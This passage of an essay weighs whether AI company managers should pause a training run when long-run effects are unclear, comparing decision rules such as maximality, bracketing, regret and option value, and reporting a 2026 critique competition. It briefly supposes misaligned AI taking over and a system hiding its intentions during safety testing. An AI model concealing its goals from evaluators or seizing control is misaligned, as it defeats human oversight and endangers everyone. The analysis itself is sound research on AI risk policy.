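Critics who win this point still can't go back to ignoring remote effects. DiGiovanni points out that someone who accepts the normative premise and trusts best guesses should look for the intervention that does best after weighing as many strange considerations as possible. He grants that people have argued that work on extinction risk passes this test, but thinks they need to argue this much more carefully.

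### Whether unknown effects cancel out

The most natural objection to the empirical premise is that the unknown effects should cancel out in expectation if nobody knows whether they are good or bad on balance. Greaves reasoned this way about the old lady crossing the road, and DiGiovanni cites similar remarks by MacAskill and Soares.

He replies that you can no longer treat the unknown effects as balanced once you discover a new possibility. Suppose you campaign for the welfare of digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences) and at first assume that the unknown effects balance out. Then you realize that the campaign might help misaligned AI take over by making people sympathize with it. Discovering this harm is some evidence that there are others you haven't thought of, though you might also suspect that you notice harms more easily than benefits. It would be a remarkable coincidence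 if these two considerations were equally strong.

A commenter, Robi Rahman, answered that this is good news, because someone who learns which way their estimate is biased can correct it and act. DiGiovanni replied that the information supports several corrections, and that their combined effect is unclear.

In July 2026 DiGiovanni answered questions about the sequence in a forum session, *AMA*. One participant described an urn of biased coins in which every coin that favors grey has a counterpart that favors black to the same degree. If you draw a coin without knowing its bias, you should be exactly 50% confident that it will land on grey. The participant asked why the unknown effects of an act shouldn't be treated the same way. DiGiovanni agreed about the coin, but said that people can have general reasons to think unknown possibilities aren't symmetric, even if they can't name any of those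 possibilities.

The participant then asked whether those general reasons limit how much the unknown effects could change the comparison. If they do, an act with large enough known benefits could still be the better choice. DiGiovanni's case is strongest if there is no such limit, or if the limit is very high compared with the known benefits of any act. Greaves and MacAskill seem to think the known benefits are large enough. They believe that every reasonable set of probabilities gives work on AI risk an expected benefit of more than 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this badly underestimates how such work could backfire.

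Another reader objected that the story about digital minds is far-fetched, and that if people search hard for ways an intervention could backfire and find only far-fetched ones, this is evidence that there are no serious ones. That seems right, but it gives little reassurance about a halt to AI training, because people have already found ordinary ways for that to backfire, such as a less careful rival taking the lead.

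### Where everyday decisions end

People also face unawareness when they choose a sandwich. They haven't thought of every possible outcome and have no complete model of what will happen, but they aren't clueless about which sandwich to choose. According to DiGiovanni, Richard Ngo asks why people should be clueless about improving the world when it involves the same kind of difficulties. This objection applies to both the conceptual and the empirical premise.

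DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree. People understand how sandwiches affect them and have eaten many without disaster. His threshold is the point at which a comparison begins to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Choosing lunch doesn't reach that point, but judging an act's total effect on the universe does, because people understand the mechanisms much less well and have often had to reverse their conclusions.

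*The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a competition for critiques of the argument, objects that it is unclear where this line falls. DiGiovanni recognizes a version of this problem. Some cases are still clear, just as some men are clearly bald even though nobody knows how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. The uncertainty matters more for cases near the line. Whether a six-month halt would lead a rival to release a stronger model seems closer to the lunch example than to the fate of the universe. The managers can make a reasonable forecast about the rival, but that doesn't mean they can forecast the value of everything that follows.

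Ngo's point raises the question of whether better theories could help. A participant in *AMA* asked DiGiovanni whether people would still be clueless about building a movement for AI safety if they had a good theory of movements that try to shape powerful technologies. He suspected they would, because such a theory would have to cover a huge number of interacting causes in fine detail, and accuracy over a few years wouldn't show that it worked over much longer periods. But he found this hard to judge without knowing what the theory would look like, and he thought sufficiently advanced AI might get around the problem.

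### Whether extinction is an easier target

In a forum comment on another essay about unawareness, Charbel Raphael defends work on extinction risk by saying that it doesn't require estimating all effects until the end of time. He says people can focus on a specific problem, the probability of extinction, and look for interventions that plausibly reduce it, as they do with other problems.

The comment correctly describes how people make progress, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks safety researchers must first work out what alien civilizations would do. Caring about the people alive today is reason enough to want to prevent extinction. But the comment describes the probability of extinction as measurable, and nobody has measured it or how any intervention changes it.

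It also doesn't answer DiGiovanni's two doubts. To justify the work by its effects on everyone, a person still needs to think that preventing extinction makes the whole future better, and that the intervention prevents more extinction than it causes. Knowing which outcomes are better isn't always enough. DiGiovanni describes an intervention that moves ten percentage points of probability from the rogue state to the benevolent one and one point from the rogue state to the malevolent one, where benevolent is better than rogue and rogue is better than malevolent. This looks like an excellent bargain. But if the benevolent state were only 0.01 units better than the rogue one, and the malevolent state a whole unit worse (invented figures), the net effect would be

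0.10 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 1 = −0.009.

People who think extinction or the loss of human control is by far the worst outcome will find those figures implausible, and on their view the intervention would be clearly good. They would still need a reason to believe that it changes the probabilities as described.

### Have new considerations really reversed old verdicts?

DiGiovanni also supports the empirical premise with a historical argument. People trying to improve the world have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a seemingly good intervention look bad, so they should expect to discover more. Early warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, for example, may have inspired people to found the companies that now build it. Campaigns that persuade people to eat less beef may increase animal suffering if people eat chicken instead, because it takes many more chickens to provide the same amount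 of meat.

Ben West challenged these examples in the July session. He asked for a clear case in which people were confident that an act was good, then learned of a new consideration and became confident that it was bad. He doubted that early warnings about AI qualified, because he thought most people who gave them had known that the warnings might do harm.

DiGiovanni answered in *AMA* that this standard is too strict. If people who are very unsure about an act consider it good on balance, and then consider it bad on balance after learning something new, that is some evidence that their first verdict was fragile. He offered the beef campaigns as perhaps the best example that meets West's standard.

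The follow-up objection was that even these examples don't involve unawareness, because people knew about the risks and misjudged their size. In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" for the danger of drawing attention to something harmful, and someone at a 2015 conference said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did more harm than good for this reason. An essay from 2007 may have described the problem with replacing beef. DiGiovanni replied that knowing about a risk in outline isn't the same as understanding how it would come about, so these are arguably cases of the coarse kind of unawareness.

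That reply makes the historical argument easier to support but weaker. If every badly judged risk counts as unawareness, there are plenty of examples, but most are ordinary forecasting mistakes, which people can learn from and correct. It is also unclear whether the AI example is a reversal, because nobody knows whether the early warnings did more harm than good. They may also have led to much of the safety research that now exists.

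Older cases may be better evidence. Greaves and MacAskill mention that someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, with no idea what science would later do for people. A participant in *AMA* gave the example of the alchemists who developed gunpowder while looking for eternal life and could hardly have imagined modern warfare. One reply was that studies of historical persistence tend to find weaker effects than such stories suggest, and that someone else would probably have discovered gunpowder eventually.

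The same discussion produced some evidence against expecting endless reversals. Ten years ago, people in effective altruism often talked about finding new considerations that would overturn their priorities. By 2026, according to one participant, they mostly discussed more precise versions of the same ideas. They might have found the most important considerations already, or they might have stopped looking for new ones.

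## How decision rules treat an unclear sign

Managers who can't tell whether halting a training run would help still have to decide, because continuing it is also a choice. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for people whose evidence supports a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Two companies whose managers hold the same beliefs could act differently because they follow different rules.

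The table below uses assignments A, B and C from the earlier example about the effects of a pause, and adds a third option, slowing the run down, whose figures are also invented. Columns A to C give the percentage chance of catastrophe.

| Option | A | B | C | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Pause | 8 | 9 | 13 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
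| Slow down | 9.5 | 9.8 | 11 | 10.1 | 11 | 1.5 |

The average gives the three assignments equal weight. An option's regret on an assignment is how many percentage points worse it does than the best option there. On assignment C, for example, pausing gives 13% and continuing gives 10%, so pausing has a regret of 3.

### One best guess

Under the standard rule, the managers give each assignment a weight and choose the option with the lowest expected risk. With equal weights, continuing and pausing tie at 10%, and slowing down is slightly worse.

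Small changes in the weights break the tie. If A and B get equal weight, pausing is better whenever C gets less than a third. A manager who gives C 30% should pause, which lowers the risk from 10% to 9.85%. One who gives it 36% should continue, because pausing would raise the risk to 10.12%. It is hard to imagine evidence that would show which weight is right. If the catastrophe is extinction, the difference between 9.85% and 10% is 12 million expected deaths among eight billion people.

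Equal weights are less neutral than they may look, because they depend on how someone lists the possibilities. A pause helps on both A and B, so a manager could treat them as one view with an 8.5% risk from pausing. Giving half the weight to this view and half to C makes the expected risk of pausing 10.75%, so the manager should continue. The same problem arose with the colors of the book on the shelf.

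People who favor acting on a best guess can admit all this and reply that the managers have to rely on something. A best guess at least uses everything the managers believe about which assignment is more likely, while most of the other rules ignore those beliefs. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* adds that people who gave up every conclusion they couldn't prove to an opponent's satisfaction would have almost no beliefs left.

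### Maximality

Under maximality, an option is permissible unless another has higher expected value on every assignment in the set. The managers may then choose any of the three options, because no option is better than another on all three assignments. Pausing has the highest expected value on A and B, followed by slowing down and then continuing, and the order is reversed on C.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) defends the rule for people who judge acts by their total consequences. It argues that if no available option is better than pausing, such a person has no grounds for forbidding a pause.

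Mogensen (2020) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that the rule is plausible but causes trouble for effective altruists, who try to rank causes by how much good they do. One of his examples is a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Most people who compare charities think the nets do far more good.

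Kollin and colleagues put invented numbers on the case. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. Future generations lose 100 if the world's resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. A donation to Make-A-Wish leaves the chance of depletion at 30%, so its expected value is

1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6.

The nets change the size of the population, and the donor can only say that the resulting chance of depletion is between 30% and 80%. The nets' expected value therefore ranges from 15 to −60. Since 6 lies inside that range, maximality permits either donation.

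Mogensen concludes that we lack a compelling decision theory that fits a longtermist perspective, reflects how deep our uncertainty is, and supports the usual priorities of effective altruists. The managers are in the same position as the donor. If their set of probabilities is wide enough, maximality permits every option they were seriously considering.

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni grants that this is counterintuitive but says the fault arguably lies in the aim of judging acts by all their effects on everyone, rather than in the rule. That is a fair defense of maximality, but it doesn't help someone who has that aim and has to decide soon.

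### Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited

A standard objection is that people who leave some options unranked can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Suppose each change of plan distracts the security team, so that switching from continuing to pausing and back raises the risk to 10.1% on every assignment. Managers who follow maximality may switch from continuing to pausing, because neither is better. They may then switch back, because pausing isn't better than continuing at a 10.1% risk either. They end up with a higher risk on every assignment than if they had never switched. Managers with one best guess would have refused at least one of the two switches.

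Kollin and colleagues reply with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's method of wise choice, in which people judge whole plans. The method rules out "switch and switch back" because that plan is worse than "never switch", which was available at the start. The managers may still adopt "switch and stay", and they never have to choose an option that they consider worse than another.

A small drawback of this reply is that the managers' second choice depends partly on an option they no longer have. The reply also works best when they expect both decisions. If they don't expect the chance to switch back, they avoid the loss only if they remember where they started and treat that as a reason against the offer.

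### Rules that forbid more

Some rules narrow the choice. One allows an option only if it is best on at least one weighting of A, B and C. This excludes slowing down, because slowing down beats continuing only if A and B together get a lot of weight compared with C, and pausing is better still on any such weighting.

This result depends on the figures, so the rule is not a general argument against compromises. If slowing down gave risks of 9.2%, 9.6% and 10.7%, it would be the best option for someone who split their weight evenly between A and C, with an expected risk of 9.95%, compared with 10% for continuing and 10.5% for pausing.

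A cautious person might choose the option whose worst case is least bad. That rule favors continuing, where the risk never exceeds 10%, over pausing, where it could reach 13%. It does so because C is the most alarming assignment on the list, even though advocates of a pause often appeal to caution. If the managers added an assignment on which continuing gave 20%, slowing down 18% and pausing 15%, the same rule would favor pausing. The rule also ignores everything except the worst cases, so it would still favor continuing even if pausing lowered the risk to 1% on assignment A.

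Another rule minimizes the largest regret. It favors slowing down, which has regrets of 1.5, 0.8 and 1, while continuing has a regret of 2 on A and pausing has a regret of 3 on C. Many people find this rule attractive because it keeps the managers from being badly wrong either way.

But regret depends on which options are available. Suppose the board forbids a pause. The largest regret is then 0.5 for continuing and 1 for slowing down, so the managers should continue. They would have slowed down if a pause were allowed, so losing an option they weren't going to choose changes their decision. Defenders can answer that regret is about missed opportunities, which do depend on what was available. That makes sense as psychology, but the managers learn nothing new from the board's ban about how dangerous it is to slow down.

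### A coin that beats slowing down

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness, whose conclusion is that nobody is justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds. The competition drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton (one of Kollin's co-authors) and DiGiovanni.

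Thornley (2026) won first prize for *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. He imagines that you are so clueless about a claim that your set of probabilities for it includes some below 1% and some above 99%. You can take a bet that saves 100 people if the claim is true, take a bet that saves 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Neither bet is better than saving one person under every probability in your set. Still, it seems wrong to save only one person, because under each probability at least one of the bets does far better.

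His second step makes this precise. Toss a fair coin, and take the first bet on heads and the second on tails. Whatever the probability of the claim, you now expect to save 50 people. The coin toss therefore beats the sure thing on every assignment, and by DiGiovanni's own standards you are justified in preferring it. More generally, if an option isn't best on any assignment in the set, some random mixture of the other options beats it on all of them. (The mathematical result behind this assumes that the set includes the weightings in between.)

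The three-option table has an example. If the managers pause with probability 0.3 and otherwise continue, the risk on assignment A is

0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.4%,

and on B and C it is 9.7% and 10.9%. Slowing down gives 9.5%, 9.8% and 11%, so it is worse on every assignment. Maximality permits slowing down only as long as nobody thinks of the coin. Randomizing also changes the answer of the regret rule, since pausing with probability 0.4 has a largest regret of only 1.2.

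Thornley proposes avoiding options that are never best and choosing one that is uniquely best on some assignment of probabilities. You could find one by asking which probabilities you would give if forced to name numbers, then choosing whatever is best on those. He remarks that this brings clueless people almost back to where they began, choosing the option that does best on a single set of probabilities.

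Thornley also offered a test for finding bad options in real life. He argued that donating exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish is surely never best, because no amount of armchair reflection could show that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter replied that ruling out the $5 donation requires showing that something else is always strictly better, and $4.99 might be just as good. Thornley conceded that the test doesn't rule actions out. The alternative is to ask directly whether reflection could make an action come out best, which he admits is much harder to answer.

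Clifton called the argument "really neat" but was not much persuaded, because an option can be uniquely best on one assignment and terrible on another. His example is staying at a relatively responsible AI company, which might be best on one assignment, while leaving to push for a pause is best on another. He is reluctant to let such weak support override other moral views.

Clifton also doubts that anyone has to prefer the coin. The managers know that once it lands they will either pause or continue, and they don't consider either better than slowing down. It would be odd to prefer the toss to slowing down and then lose that preference whichever way the coin landed. He suggested adding assignments to the set until the preference disappears. Thornley replied that some of the added assignments would be absurd, such as one on which a coin landing heads makes an unrelated claim almost certainly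 false.

Even if Thornley is right about the coin, the managers' main question stays open. His rule forbids slowing down but permits both pausing and continuing, because each of those is uniquely best on some assignment. The rule refutes the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it doesn't show whether a pause would do more good than harm.

### Letting preferences come in degrees

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second prize, Vinding (2026) objects that maximality gives a single dissenting assignment a complete veto. In his example, a group of beings will be tortured for life unless you act. On nearly every assignment your act prevents the torture, but on one it prevents nothing and adds a nanosecond of torture. Maximality then permits you to do nothing. If slight new evidence removed that nanosecond, you would suddenly be required to act.

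Vinding thinks one option can be better than another to some degree. To illustrate, he compares an act with doing nothing by adding the lowest and highest expected values in the act's range and dividing the sum by the range's width. The result is 1 or more when the whole range is favorable, which he counts as fully better. It falls gradually to −1 as the range becomes wholly unfavorable.

Treat continuing as doing nothing, and count each percentage point of risk removed as one unit of value. A pause then has values of 2, 1 and −3, so its degree is

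(−3 + 2) / (2 + 3) = −0.2.

Continuing is slightly better than slowing down, which has values from −1 to 0.5 and a degree of about −0.33. Suppose new evidence steadily lowers the risk that assignment C gives to pausing. The degree for pausing is 0 when that risk is 12%, 0.33 at 11%, and about 0.9 at 10.1%. Under maximality, this evidence would make no difference until the risk reached 10%.

This rule also lets foreseeable benefits count when long-run effects are unclear. If an act does a known amount of good *d*, and its other effects could be anywhere from −*h* to *h*, its degree is *d*/*h* as long as *h* is larger than *d*. Greater uncertainty about the future therefore weakens the case for the act but doesn't eliminate it. Vinding would use such rules mainly to support better research and flexible resources.

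Mogensen, one of the judges, pointed out that maximality is meant to answer the yes-or-no question of whether one option is preferable to another, and wasn't sure what a partial answer would mean. Clifton, another judge, thought the limits of anyone's set of probabilities are too vague for the formula to give even a partial answer. In the table, lowering the worst figure for a pause from 13% to 11.5% changes the answer from continuing to pausing, and nobody could defend either figure as the exact limit.

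Clifton's other objection is that adding the same consequence to two options can reverse Vinding's comparison of them. Vinding takes the difference between the midpoints of the options' ranges and divides it by half their combined width. Suppose another danger, which the managers can't affect, adds four points of risk on assignment A and none on B or C. Continuing now gives 14%, 10% and 10%, with a midpoint of 12%. Pausing gives 12%, 9% and 13%, with a midpoint of 11%. The rule now favors pausing to a degree of 0.25, although pausing changes the risk by the same amount as before on every assignment.

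Vinding replied that this could be reasonable, because the managers are comparing their expectations about the total outcome, and the extra danger changes those expectations. Clifton prefers to use the midpoint of the differences between two options. This avoids the reversal but can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Vinding's complaint about the veto seems right to me, and the torture case is hard to dismiss. But his formula doesn't help managers whose figures are guesses, because it depends entirely on the highest and lowest figures. It would be more useful to managers who had good reasons for both ends of the range and were unsure only about the middle.

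The judges kept back a further prize of up to $50,000 for an essay that changed their minds. Aldred and Tremlett say it remains open.

### Bracketing

Unlike the rules so far, bracketing leaves some of an act's effects out of the comparison. Many people think a donor should buy the malaria nets because they clearly help children, while their effects on distant generations are unpredictable. Kollin and colleagues turn this reasoning into a decision rule with two versions.

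Bottom-up bracketing starts with individuals. For each one, you ask whether the same option is at least as good on every assignment. You set aside everyone for whom the answer is no, then add up the effects on the rest. In the donation case, you set aside future generations and count only the two children, so the nets are better by 10 to 1.

Top-down bracketing starts with groups whose total welfare gives a clear comparison between the options, and keeps only those that you can't enlarge without making the comparison unclear. You then prefer an option if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one. In the donation case, the only such group is the two children, so you again prefer the nets.

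The versions give different answers when uncertainties about individuals offset each other. The next table shows an example from Kollin and colleagues, with names and a setting added. Ann is a shareholder, and Bob and Cara live in different towns. The outcome for the towns depends on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | If the event happens: Ann, Bob, Cara | If it doesn't: Ann, Bob, Cara | Total |
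|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| Pause | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

It is unclear whether continuing or pausing is better for Bob, and the same is true for Cara. Bottom-up bracketing therefore ignores them both and favors continuing, which is better for Ann. But the total for all three people is 20 with a pause and 11 without one, whatever happens. Top-down bracketing counts all three because their totals can be clearly compared, so it favors a pause. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason.

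Another second-prize essay, by the pseudonymous "Impartial Partially", defends the bottom-up version. It argues that our reasons for helping come from particular people, and that a total isn't a person with complaints. Ann has a definite complaint against pausing, while Bob and Cara can't tell which option is worse for them.

Mogensen replied by giving the name "Twiggy" to whoever would get 20 from the pause. Twiggy would get nothing from continuing, so Twiggy also has a definite complaint, and it is far bigger than Ann's. Whether bottom-up bracketing favors Ann therefore depends on how one picks out the people who count. DiGiovanni is more sympathetic to the essay, but he doubts that the best-motivated forms of bracketing will guide action in practice. Even the malaria nets are probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and nobody knows how these effects balance.

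### Rankings that go in a circle

The main objection to both versions is that they can rank options in a circle. Kollin and colleagues give a case involving two people and, again, an event whose probability could be anything.

| Option | If the event happens: Ann, Bob | If it doesn't: Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| *b* | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| *c* | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

It is unclear whether *a* or *b* is better for Bob, so the choice depends on Ann's interests, and *a* wins. For the same reason, *b* beats *c*. But Bob clearly gains more from having *c* instead of *a* than Ann loses, so *c* beats *a*. So each option beats one of the others and loses to the third.

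If all three are available at once, Kollin and colleagues would permit any of them. The greater danger is that someone trades round the circle and accepts a loss on the way. Their solution, similar to the reply about switching plans, is to first discard every plan that is clearly worse in total than another workable plan, which removes any plan that ends in a needless loss. Bracketing is then used only to choose among the plans left.

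They aren't confident that this is the best way to extend bracketing to a series of decisions. It may fail when people could gather information that would change whom they set aside, and it sometimes gives them too little reason to do so. This is a serious problem for the managers, who could learn a lot about their rivals before deciding.

### What bracketing implies for a pause

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favors causes that help people soon. We can often tell what a donation will do for its first recipients but rarely what it will do for people in a thousand years, so under bracketing we usually set the later effects aside. They reject the reply that some events, such as extinction, have such lasting effects that their value is clear, because attempts to prevent these events can backfire in the ways Friederich described.

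Bracketing removes distant generations from the comparison, so people who want a pause for the sake of those alive today may expect it to support them. It does remove one of their problems, because they no longer have to decide whether human survival makes the universe as a whole better.

Bracketing doesn't remove the doubt about whether a pause lowers the risk. In the three-option table, a pause by one company makes a living person safer on A and B and less safe on C. If all living people face the same risks, the comparison is unclear for each of them and for the whole group. Bracketing would then set aside the people the pause was supposed to protect.

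The effects that remain after bracketing could even count against a pause. Kollin and colleagues suggest that the units one brackets might be short episodes in a life, or regions of space and time, rather than whole people. Suppose a pause certainly delays some useful AI services for six months and has an unclear effect on the years after that. If the units are whole lives, the delay is a minor part of a comparison that remains unclear. If they are six-month episodes, the delay is a clear loss and the later years are set aside, so bracketing favors continuing. It's hard to believe that the decision should depend on how finely the managers divide people's lives.

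A worldwide pause that also covered chips might do better. If it eliminated overhang and displacement, the risk would be 6% on assignment A, 7% on B and 9% on C, all below the 10% from continuing. It would then make living people safer on every assignment, and bracketing would let the managers act on that without settling what happens in the far future.

Even so, the losses to living people have to stay small enough. A decades-long halt would delay medical advances, and an 80-year-old might lose more from that than they gain from a lower risk of catastrophe. Bottom-up bracketing counts that loss alongside the gains of younger people. Under top-down bracketing, there may also be several largest groups, including some future people, that favor different options, in which case it doesn't rank the options.

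### Good enough on most assignments

Kollin and colleagues mention Thorstad and Mogensen's objection that choice rules for sets of probabilities have various faults, such as permitting too much. One response is to settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Robust satisficing, which Mogensen and Thorstad have also written about, means choosing an option with acceptable results across as wide a range of probability assignments as possible.

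In the table, this depends on how much risk is acceptable. If the limit is 10%, continuing meets it on all three assignments, and each of the other options meets it on only two. If the limit is 9.5%, continuing never meets it, slowing down meets it on A, and pausing meets it on A and B. So managers who accept a 10% chance of catastrophe should continue, while those who insist on 9.5% should pause. If they insist on 5%, none of these options qualifies, and they need to look for others, such as helping to bring about a halt that includes their rivals.

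The rule lets people openly debate an acceptable level of risk, as they do for bridges and medicines. But it counts assignments regardless of how plausible they are, so dividing A into two similar assignments could change the result, much as it could with equal weights.

Managers could also rely on rules of thumb, such as "don't train a model you can't secure" or "fix known faults before going further". These don't require probabilities and are harder to bend when a deadline approaches. Companies can check them against past incidents. After the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic could see which precautions would have stopped their agents. Nobody can check in the same way whether a rule prevents catastrophe, and a rule that works well against break-ins might do nothing about a rival's lead.

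### Duties that don't depend on the total

The managers may also have reasons that don't depend on adding up consequences. *A case for ignoring unawareness*, another competition entry, starts from the idea that if DiGiovanni is right and no act is better than any other, people may as well assume he is wrong. But it acknowledges that other moral reasons, which his argument leaves in place, could decide what to do in that case.

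Thornley also accepts that an act his rule forbids can be right overall, because the rule is only about impartial consequences. He compares such an act to refusing to push someone in front of a runaway trolley, which can be right even though pushing them would save five others.

A duty can also clearly favor one option when the total effect is unclear. Under assignment C, a pause raises the overall risk through overhang and displacement, but it may still lower the risk that the company's own systems cause the catastrophe. Managers who think they are mainly responsible for what their own systems do could therefore have a reason to pause under all three assignments.

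Such a duty has to be limited to dangers that the company creates fairly directly. If it covered every remote harm that an act might lead to, the managers would face the paralysis that Mogensen and MacAskill described. If assignment C is correct and the catastrophe is extinction, managers who pause to obey even this limited duty add three percentage points to everyone's risk, or 240 million expected deaths.

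## Whether a pause keeps options open

Managers who can't tell whether a pause would help or harm may see that uncertainty as a reason to pause. They can restart a training run later but can't undo a catastrophe, and during the pause they may learn whether they were heading for one. This argument assumes that building a dangerous system may be irreversible, that people can end a pause when they choose to, and that they will know more by then.

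The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general argument in 1974. They considered whether to develop a natural area, such as a forest, when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth if left alone. The land can still be developed later, but once that happens the forest can't be recovered. Arrow and Fisher showed that if better information is coming, someone who compares only today's expected benefits will develop too readily, even if they don't mind taking risks. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists use the term option value for what you gain by keeping a choice open until you know more.

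### What waiting is worth

In an invented example, building a system now has a 10% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise gains 20. Its expected value is

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

Waiting lowers the value of the outcome by 2, so it is better than building now only if the managers learn something useful during the wait. If they learn for certain whether the system is dangerous, they will build it only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16. If they learn nothing, they face the same choice as before, and waiting is worth 6, which is 2 less than building now.

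Real learning would fall in between. Suppose the managers develop a test that catches half of dangerous systems and never flags a safe one as dangerous. Waiting is worth 18 − 5 − 2 = 11. If the test also flags one safe system in five, the value of waiting drops to 14.4 − 5 − 2 = 7.4, and the managers would do slightly better to build at once.

A delay can also be worthwhile if safety work makes the system less dangerous, even if no one learns whether it is dangerous. Cutting the chance of the loss from 10% to 8% makes waiting worth 8.4. This gain comes from reduced risk rather than option value, so a manager who expects it is relying on an ordinary forecast about safety research.

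All these sums assume that the managers can build the system after the wait. Suppose instead that the pause becomes permanent with probability *q*, and that permanence forfeits the gain. With full learning, waiting is worth

18(1 − *q*) − 2,

which falls to 8 when *q* is about 0.44. With the test that catches half of dangerous systems and gives no false alarms, it falls to 8 when *q* is only about 0.23. So the less people expect to learn, the more confident they need to be that the pause will end.

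### Whether people would end it

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, divided past moratoria into those that soon ended and those that became lasting bans. The pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research ended within a few years. He put the bans on human cloning and on editing human embryos in the second group, along with the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which a treaty made law in 1963. The nuclear test moratorium fits less neatly, because the Soviet Union and the United States resumed testing in 1961. His most worrying example is Germany, which suspended part of its nuclear power program for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later closed every plant.

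He thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. This isn't an estimate of *q*, because it includes restrictions that people would eventually lift and isn't conditional on a pause having been declared.

His reasons are directly relevant to *q*, however. If developers must prove a system is safe before resuming, that may take decades, because the system might be hiding its intentions. Overhang would make restarting look more dangerous the longer the pause lasted. Other groups, such as workers afraid for their jobs, might also take over the cause and keep the ban for their own reasons.

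*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes how a pause could go on forever if officials keep postponing the launch each time the date arrives, as someone who has resolved to swim may keep putting off getting into cold water. This could happen even if nobody is inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group will prefer to wait a few more decades and will then hand over to another group that feels the same.

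Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argued in November 2026 that the risk of never restarting is low. Part of Barnett's own essay supports her. He thinks a country that broke a worldwide ban could become enormously rich, and that falling prices would make the ban increasingly hard to enforce. Even a ban that made computer hardware eleven times as expensive might delay cheap training by only about a decade. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, and he doesn't find a truly permanent pause particularly plausible. One commenter replied that governments would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted a police state. If so, *q* is small, but a worldwide pause is also unlikely to last as long as its supporters want.

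The halts of 2026 are also weak evidence that a pause can be reversed, since OpenAI restarted its paused training within weeks. But a company losing customers has strong reasons to restart, while a government that has just passed a popular ban may have no reason to lift it.

A pause with a fixed end date is less likely to become permanent, but the date may arrive before anyone has learned enough. *Mitigating pause failures*, by the campaign group PauseAI, instead proposes a pause that lasts until there is broad consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. This leaves time to learn but raises *q*, since a broad consensus may never form. PauseAI itself discusses the danger that AI development becomes taboo and its benefits never arrive.

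### What waiting costs people alive today

The loss from waiting might be greater than 2. Bostrom's paper examines how large it could be, counting only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including aging. He therefore compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

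His simplest model has no timing in it. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

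In his next model, developers choose when to launch, and safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year. Let *p* be that probability now and *r* the rate at which it is falling. People die at a rate *m*₀ of 2.5% a year before a launch and *m*₁ of about 0.07% a year after a successful one. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

*r* × *p* > *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

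The left side is the risk that waiting removes, and the right side is roughly the risk of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, a year's delay has to remove about 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. If it is 50%, about 1.2 points are enough. Bostrom's formula gives these best waiting times:

| Probability of catastrophe now | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
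|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

The percentages are fractions of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall reduces a 50% risk to 45%. Long waits make sense only when the danger is great and safety research makes steady, moderate progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait brings most of the benefit, and if it is very slow, most people would die before they could benefit.

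In the model, delaying superintelligence by six months shortens the life expectancy of people alive now by as much as adding about 1.1 percentage points of risk. A six-month pause would therefore raise their life expectancy under the earlier assignment A, where it cuts the risk from 10% to 8%, but lower it slightly under assignment B, where it cuts the risk only to 9%.

Bostrom adds several refinements to the model, none of which overturns the general pattern. A later launch looks better if people care less about distant years, or if they value each extra year less the longer their life already is. Launching earlier looks better if life afterwards would be much more pleasant, or if the interests of the old, the sick and the poor get extra weight, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. An independent cure for aging would make long delays much less harmful.

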